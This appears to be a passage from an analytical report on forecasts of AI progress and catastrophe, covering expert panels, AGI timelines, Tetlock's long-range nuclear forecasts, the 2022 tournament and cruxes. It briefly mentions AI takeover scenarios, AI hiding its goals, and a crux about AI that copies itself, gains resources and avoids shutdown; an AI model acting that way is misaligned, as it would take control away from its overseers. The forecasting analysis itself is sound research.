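Calculating an overall risk from these forecasts requires an estimate of how likely rapid progress is. In the institute's first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, they predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. These figures are predicted shares of the panel, so they do not directly give the probability of either scenario.

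The answer to that question is a predicted share of votes. A member who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" answers 23%. A member who sees a 23% chance that everyone chooses "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody does also has an average expectation of 23%. Even a unanimous vote for "rapid" would show only that it was the closest of the three descriptions offered (the third was "moderate"), not that AI could do everything in it.

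Readers, including titotal, pointed this out in November 2025, and the institute corrected the report. The correction matters for the risk forecasts because multiplying a share of votes by a 10% risk of catastrophe doesn't give a meaningful result. If moderate progress carries a risk between the other two, the overall risk for 2100 should lie between 2% and 10%, and the vote shares can't narrow that range.

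### Smaller disasters and failing democracies

The median expert on the panel gives a 62% chance of a much smaller disaster before the end of 2050, in which an event driven by AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster says 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event does happen, both experts and superforecasters give a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. For the median expert, this implies an overall chance of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Panel members most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

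The 62% lends little support to the forecasts of catastrophe, because fifty deaths are one sixteen-millionth of the 800 million that a catastrophe requires. The panel's 16% by 2031 also looks low beside the MIT study from the same summer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that the experts in that study judged all 24 kinds of risk more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes. They put 18 of the risks at 10% or more within five years. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be at least 85%. If they all tended to happen together, it might be little more than 10%. The panel's 16% fits only the lower end of that range, even though $100 billion in losses was enough to count in both surveys. The MIT study also counted civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, which may explain part of the gap.

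The panel's question about democracy used the Economist Intelligence Unit's index, which classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expects the number of authoritarian countries in this group to stay about the same through 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will also be authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that at least three will. Experts who expected more authoritarian countries argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. A country that becomes authoritarian by 2040 may become democratic again by 2060, so the forecast is about conditions in which lock-in could begin rather than lock-in itself.

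Cybercrime losses can be checked against expert forecasts every year. Victims reported nearly $21 billion of losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

Experts and superforecasters also gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey wave closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension didn't count because the question covers only first releases, and Anthropic had already released both models.

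### When the panel expects AGI

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports AGI forecasts from the eighth wave of a panel survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as an AI system on the market that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

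These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. With that included, the chance of AGI is about 20% by 2039, 40% (not 50%) by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

The definition is also very demanding. An AI that beat nearly every programmer, lawyer and scientist but was a mediocre diplomat would not qualify. Such a system might still be able to automate AI research or take over, which is one reason a median date of 2050 for AGI is compatible with some risk of catastrophe by 2030.

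The institute asks the same people some questions more than once, so it can track how their opinions change. In mid-2025 and again in this wave, members rated the impact AI would have by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered, this is a real change of opinion, whereas in a survey with a new sample each time, some of the change may come from who happened to reply. The increase may still be too small. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had underestimated the pace of progress over the previous 18 months, and before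 the wave closed, one model had nearly reached the task length the panel forecast for the end of 2026.

The tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, was about benefits, but one answer bears on the economic route to permanent control. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% in recent decades, and gives only a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. In Davidson's scenario, the leading country outgrows the rest of the world because its growth keeps accelerating. Most of the panel doubts that growth will keep accelerating, even with AI that can match the best humans at physical work. The panel may be underrating such AI, but its forecasts give little support to Davidson's scenario.

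### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey, conducted in October 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Taken together, they gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task. They gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116 that all human occupations would become fully automatable.

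An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better than people, it is hard to see why any occupation would stay out of their reach for another 69 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, treats the later date as also requiring businesses to use the machines. Slow adoption would explain a long delay, but the question used the word "automatable", which means that machines could do the job, whether or not anyone lets them. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of tests and benchmarks, while "occupation" makes them think of a nurse or a judge.

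*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same gap among 352 researchers surveyed in 2016, who expected full automation much later than machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave full automation a 50% chance within 122 years, or by about 2138. The 50% date was 2164 in a 2022 survey and 2116 a year later. The 10% date hardly moved, from 2036 in the first survey to 2037 in the latest. For planners worried about early arrival, the 10% date has therefore been much more stable than the better-known median.

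Sarma and colleagues note that even with one definition, the framing of a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. People answer inconsistently when asked in which year the chance reaches 50% and when asked what the chance is in a given year. The expected dates for machines doing every task moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, and Sarma and colleagues find that prediction markets and models based on computing power moved in the same direction. The shift toward earlier dates is therefore more believable than any particular year.

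Grace and colleagues also asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had no deadline, and a takeover that killed nobody would count. The median of 1,321 answers was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. The median, which is the usual headline figure, describes a typical researcher. Someone who considers all 1,321 respondents equally likely to be right should instead use the mean, which is about three times as high.

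In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still called the 2023 AI Impacts survey the most recent large expert survey. AI Impacts had by then published a reanalysis of the answers and an explanation of its methods, but no new round. On 7 November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. This policy preference can't replace a probability estimate, because a researcher who puts the risk at 1% may want a slowdown, while one who puts it at 20% may think a slowdown would only help a less careful rival.

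### Who answers

Who agrees to answer can matter as much as how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people who answered a version of the same extinction question before a talk at Harvard. People who attend a talk about AI and extinction are likely to be worried already, although the organisers had also changed the question slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank space. Grace and colleagues checked whether some groups of researchers had been more willing to take part than others, but such checks can only compare traits that the organisers can see, which don't include how worried the people who ignored the invitation were.

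Experts' forecasts seem to depend little on their employer or discipline. The Forecasting Research Institute compared its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts in pairs on the first three waves of its panel. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would do so by chance. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. But 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, so they disagreed more about speed than about whether to worry. Twenty-five interviews are too few to overturn the panel's result, though employer may matter on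 this particular question.

Experts may also influence one another. In one exercise that compared experts with superforecasters, the organisers handed out seven earlier estimates of AI risk as background reading, and four were exactly 5%. Someone with no firm view could easily settle near that number. Agreement between surveys is weaker evidence if later respondents had read the earlier results.

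### Individual forecasts in late 2026

Some of the researchers closest to the technology gave far higher figures in the autumn of 2026 than the median expert had in the spring. In September, Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). By November he spoke of a high risk of takeover within three years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects other estimates from September, including those of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

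| Forecaster | Event | Probability | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's median expert | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2030, if progress is rapid | 1% | 0.22% |
| Hubinger | Extinction within ten years | More than 10% | More than 1% |
| Christiano | AI takeover in the coming year | Nearer to 10% than to 1% | The same |
| Williams (reported) | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% | 33% |

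The highest yearly rate is about 150 times the lowest. Some of this gap comes from differences in the events and conditions being forecast. Christiano's estimate is for an AI takeover, which need not kill anyone, and Williams assumed that governments and companies would do nothing. Such details are easily lost. For example, CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), left out Hubinger's ten-year time frame. But differences in events and conditions can't explain the whole gap, because extinction is a narrower event than the panel's catastrophe and should be less likely. The individual forecasters may know things about unreleased systems that most of the panel does not. They are also not a representative sample, since journalists have little reason to report a researcher who puts the risk at 0.1%.

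Others gave dates for capabilities instead of odds of disaster. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

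Ege Erdil was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November. His median for full automation was 2040, 76 years earlier than the median in the 2023 survey. But he also gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI would improve itself so quickly that it surpassed every human expert. Quoting only his median would wrongly suggest that he thinks there is plenty of time.

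## How accurate past long-range forecasts have been

Nobody can score the panel's forecasts for 2050 or 2100 yet, but the target dates of some long-range forecasts that people made decades ago about dangerous subjects have passed. Those forecasts are the closest thing to a track record for today's estimates of AI catastrophe, although most concern very different events.

### How to score a probability

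A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of a 90% chance of rain scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it rains and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it stays dry. Someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

A low score can be easy to get when events are rare. Suppose 12 of 100 countries will build a nuclear weapon. A forecaster who gives every country 0% averages 0.12, and one who gives every country 12% averages 0.106. Both do far better than 0.25 without knowing which countries will build one. A fair test therefore compares forecasters with a mechanical rule like these.

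### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

The longest usable record comes from a side project of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement. In 1988 and 1997, he asked people how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with at least one test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he also asked about the likelihood of 40 possible secessions and border changes. The last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the whole set in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

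| Average Brier score | Specialists | Generalists | Same probability every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | About 0.077 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.128 |

The last column gives the error score of someone who knew in advance how often such changes would happen overall, but not where or when. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was less than half that, while the well-educated generalists' error was only about a quarter lower. On borders, both groups' error was about a quarter lower, and the specialists had no advantage.

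Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear specialists had firmer knowledge because the engineering of building a bomb is much better understood than the politics of border changes. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

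When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust estimates of AI risk partly because people who study a danger for a living might be expected to exaggerate it. The nuclear forecasts are some evidence against assuming that expert alarm always reflects this bias, although they come from one field.

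Forecasts were less accurate at longer ranges. The nuclear specialists' average error rose from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25, and errors about borders grew two and a half times as fast. Some of this increase was unavoidable, because more countries change status in 25 years than in five. Always forecasting the true frequency of these changes would have given an average error of about 0.02 on the five-year nuclear questions and 0.105 on the 25-year ones. The specialists roughly matched that rule at five years and did better than it at 25.

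However, these results come from few people and even fewer events. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 were nuclear specialists. In 1997, 11 of the 34 specialized in nuclear weapons and nine in borders. They spent roughly a minute on each country. All the nuclear successes come from just three countries, two of which appeared in both years' questions. A different outcome in Pakistan alone would have changed the scores noticeably.

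The probability scale was also coarse. Forecasters could choose only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and Tetlock told them to round down to zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero. A forecaster who thought the chance was 4% gave the same answer as one who thought it was one in a million, so the study cannot show whether anyone is good at telling such small probabilities apart. Most of the dispute about extinction from AI is over probabilities in this range.

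Forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little as the period got longer. A constant 10% risk every five years compounds to 41% over 25 years. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave less for later dates than a constant risk would imply. The nuclear specialists came closest to the implied figures. A forecaster who makes the same mistake about AI would give an estimate for 2100 that is too low to fit their estimate for 2030, unless they expect the risk to fall.

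### The forecast of nuclear war

The 1997 group also forecast whether nuclear weapons would be used in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. This question is the study's closest parallel to AI catastrophe, because no one had used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945.

| Period from 1997 | Nuclear specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
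| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack happened by 2022, so the specialists scored better. But if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than everyone else, at 0.85 against 0.73. Their good record here depends on a single outcome. Even if the true risk had been 5% every year, there would have been a 28% chance of no nuclear attack in those 25 years.

The two groups also gave almost the same forecasts for 50 and 100 years, so their accuracy so far doesn't help in choosing between their longer forecasts. The answers were more closely related to a person's general view of deterrence, and those who thought it fragile gave much higher odds of war within a century. The more accurate forecasters up to 2022 tended to think deterrence was robust, but a single war would have made that view wrong. The hundred-year forecasts can be checked in 2097.

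Tetlock and colleagues recommend using the logarithmic score for disasters. If a catastrophe happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, and someone who gave it one in 10,000 gets almost the same score, 0.9998. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2, so the second person's penalty is twice as large. This encourages forecasters to take small probabilities seriously, as long as someone survives to score the forecasts.

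### Why most old forecasts have no score

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, looked for old forecasts to check because he wanted to know how far his organisation could trust forecasts of ten years or more. He learned little from them, and explains why in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*

Many past long-range forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, forecasters predicted that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a program that could only do well on IQ tests, or only beat people at chess, would count. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was easy to check.

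Even exact forecasts can be hard to score if nobody collects the right data. One forecast from 1967 was that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000. Researchers checking this forecast found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted people from the age of 15. Forecasting questions about AI have the same problem when a company stops reporting a figure or a benchmark goes out of use.

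Old forecasts also rarely came with probabilities. Getting half of them right is a good result if the forecaster gave each a 50% chance, but a poor one if the forecaster gave each 90%. Muehlhauser usually had no simple rule to compare the forecasts with, so he could not tell difficult predictions from obvious ones. Forecasters often had little reason to be careful, since apparently nobody had gone back to check the results of even the best-known studies. Muehlhauser found few differences in accuracy and could rarely tell which method had caused them.

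Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but it ran into several of these problems too. He also pointed out that Tetlock's earlier research doesn't show that experts do no better than chance after five years, though people often cite it as proof. Accuracy did fall towards chance over that time, but by less than Muehlhauser had assumed, and in 2005 Tetlock could score only a few forecasts longer than five years. The lack of good evidence therefore weakens the claim that long-range forecasting works about as much as the claim that it is impossible.

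Like earlier forecasters, Open Philanthropy's staff wrote many of their predictions quickly and too imprecisely to judge later. Tetlock put much more effort into wording his questions, so his forecasters' accuracy may not carry over to quick estimates people make at work.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided many of these faults. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half experts on particular dangers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in groups of their own kind. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the merged groups debated and made new forecasts. Participants could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others.

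The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and few people changed their minds. People who gave a high risk for AI also tended to give high risks for engineered diseases and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement may come from different general views of how fragile the world is.

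The failure to agree may also have had practical causes. Participants said afterwards that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning, and that other people's notes were hasty. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters. The experts were also not a neutral sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that includes many people who work on existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

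A separate survey of the public raised a more basic doubt about the numbers. When the institute asked people to give the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage, their answers were about a million times lower, equivalent to a drop from 5% to 1 in 20 million. An employee of the institute expected the format to affect experts and superforecasters less, but nobody had tested them. If the effect on them were a thousand times smaller, their answers would still be a thousand times lower as odds than as percentages.

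By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
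| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these count as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is about 0.58. Answering 50% to every question would have scored better than either group. But the four results are closer to one surprise than four, because the same general improvement in language models produced all of them.

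The experts forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters partly because they expected more progress, but expecting more progress made their forecasts of climate technology less accurate. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts also expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts seem to have been optimistic about technology in their own fields, and that optimism happened to be right for AI.

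Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individuals did not beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still less accurate than extending the trend. The simple methods were hard to beat partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

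The tournament's organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range estimates to believe, but the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about risk by 2100 were all close to zero. This does not prove that short-range skill is useless for judging long-range risk. When forecasters are about equally good and there are only 38 questions, luck accounts for much of the difference in their scores and could easily hide a real but modest link. But nobody can currently dismiss either the worried experts or the calmer superforecasters on their records.

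More of the tournament's questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### Forecasts of AI progress since 2021

People had underestimated AI before the tournament. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores, including MATH. According to Sarma and colleagues, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated the scores. By the second year, AI researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. This looks more like a persistent tendency to underestimate AI than a single bad guess.

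In October 2026, Todd compared many of the forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, with what had happened. He is a member of the expert panel and had argued in March 2025 that there was a good chance of AGI by 2030.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
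| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still much too low. He gives two reasons. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Second, he misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% doubles a score, and the same amount of progress again would raise a score from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

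Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd thinks the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports much worse results for bold predictions. By August 2026, the site had settled five well-known ones and marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A prediction that comes true a year late is a miss on the site but only a moderate delay by Todd's standard, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The site also picks the most attention-grabbing claims, and five are too few to judge the industry.

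Some forecasts of AI progress were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a research race leads to takeover, included many figures for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, checked those figures that February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They reported that, overall, progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, when more data had come in. Todd cites a range of 70% to 90%.

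The predictions behind this average varied widely in accuracy. The scenario had AI rising from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by the middle of 2025, but the best system reached only 74.5%. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey also overestimated progress on this test, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%. OpenAI's yearly revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo also found that AI was speeding up software research less than they had predicted, mostly because they had overestimated the effect at the start.

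Even the measured pace depends on the method. The length of coding tasks that AI could handle grew at 1.04 times the scenario's speed when compared with the intended forecasting model, but at 0.66 times when compared with the graph the team originally published, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, so others can repeat the grading.

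In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that speed, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between about August 2027 and December 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved their 65% estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The scenario, which many readers had found absurdly fast, was therefore wrong about speed by much less than most forecasters who expected slow progress in mathematics. But the grades cover only the early part of the scenario, before any system hides its goals or takes over.

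### A proof that may not count

The largest recent miss concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Mathematicians had solved only one since the prizes began in 2000. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated in a December 2024 survey when AI would solve an open problem of this kind, and their median answer was about 2054.

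The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) was less pessimistic. In August and September 2025, its members estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The experts' median estimates in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Some doubters thought language models would need a new design to produce the deep ideas these problems require.

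On 20 November 2026, about 14 months after the panel answered, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had worked with the AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the seven problems. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Kai Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it and confirmed it the next day. OpenAI had already released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

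Yet the panel's question has not resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution. Before that, a suitable journal or other outlet must publish the solution, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. For the one problem solved earlier, the institute's acceptance came seven years after publication.

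These rules can produce odd scores. A solution had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by 2027, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no". The median expert's 10% will then get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, even though AI did solve one of the problems before the 2027 deadline. The median forecast of 20% for 2030 will score 0.64 if the institute accepts a solution by the end of that year, but 0.04 if it takes until 2031.

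The superforecaster Dan Mayland read the rules and gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030, because the head of Google DeepMind had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Others may have given low figures because they thought AI would not manage it. The 20% median therefore combines beliefs about AI with beliefs about the Clay institute's timetable, so it is unclear how badly the panel underestimated AI. Todd more clearly underestimated AI, giving it only a 7% chance of solving a problem of this kind by December 2027.

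### From capability to catastrophe

A forecaster who underestimated AI's abilities has not necessarily underestimated its dangers. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that AI will match the best human researchers by 2035, and a 10% chance that such AI would then cause a catastrophe. Together these contribute 3 percentage points to the overall risk. If fast progress raises the first figure to 60% and the second stays the same, the contribution doubles to 6 points. But the second figure depends on how AI systems behave and how people respond, which mathematics tests don't measure.

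Many experts think the risk of catastrophe depends on the speed of progress, since the panel's median estimate of that risk by 2100 rose from 2% with slow progress to 10% with rapid progress. Someone who accepts these figures and has found that progress is faster than expected should move towards 10%. The record of missed benchmark forecasts gives no reason to go higher, because it does not test whether 10% is right for a world with rapid progress. However, it is a reason to expect dangerous abilities sooner, and so to start work with a long lead time earlier.

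Forecasts of AI's effects on society have been more accurate than forecasts of its abilities. Most people on the panel expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. This suggests that harms which depend on wide adoption, such as gradual disempowerment, may also lag behind AI's abilities. A takeover from inside an AI company would not require wide adoption, so it might not lag in the same way.

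The longest forecasting records cover the outcomes least like AI. Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately chose outcomes that change slowly, and used only those for which between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years. AI's abilities change far too quickly to fall within this range. Scores on FrontierMath, for example, rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months. An AI catastrophe falls below the range because it has never happened, so forecasters cannot predict it by extending a trend, the method that worked best for abilities.

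Many more skilled forecasts may not close this gap. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, at a small fraction of the cost of hiring a team. Researchers do not yet know how much of this accuracy carries over to less ordinary questions, such as what would happen to the stock market if a particular party won an election. How a safety law would affect the risk from AI is also one of these less ordinary questions.

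## Short-run tests of long-run claims

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to act on it, so researchers look for cruxes, which are questions that can be answered sooner and whose answers would change someone's view of the later outcome. For example, someone who fears AI mainly because they expect it to resist being switched off should fear it a little less if no capable system has done so by 2030. The method assumes that people can predict how they would react to evidence they haven't seen, and that the early event is connected to the late one.

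### What would change people's minds by 2030

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study in which the Forecasting Research Institute spent April and May 2023 looking for cruxes with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction by AI this century below 1%. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and other specialists, some of them suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

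Researchers call this format an adversarial collaboration. Over eight weeks, the two groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view before looking for cruxes together. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and the institute turned the best into 33 questions meant to take about ten minutes each and four meant to take about an hour each. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 would be if that event happened. The institute then calculated what each person's estimate of that risk would be if the event did not happen.

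The discussion changed the estimates little. The sceptics' median risk went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring. Each side could state the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

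The table gives some of the median answers. "Risk" means the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event (worried / sceptics) | Worried group's risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI that can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
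| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI writes new AI by itself | 10% / 2% | 30% / 21% | 0.21% / 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

Each side's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. That is reasonable, since those people would presumably have learned something important, but the question doesn't specify what. The worried group's other top questions were mostly about alignment. The sceptics cared more about lethal technology and about AI that actually sought power, because they doubted long theoretical arguments and thought it very hard to kill everyone.

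Some popular topics turned out to be almost useless as cruxes. Average American growth of 4% a year up to 2030 would not have changed the median person's view in either group. The last row of the table is striking now that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, has proved the Riemann hypothesis. In 2023 both groups thought AI was unlikely to produce new mathematics, but the worried group expected to be slightly less worried if it did, and the sceptics expected their view to barely change.

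The sceptics may have been open to evidence but expected to change their estimates only slightly because they thought persuasive evidence was very unlikely to appear. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later raise that estimate above 1%.

### One crux through Bayes' rule

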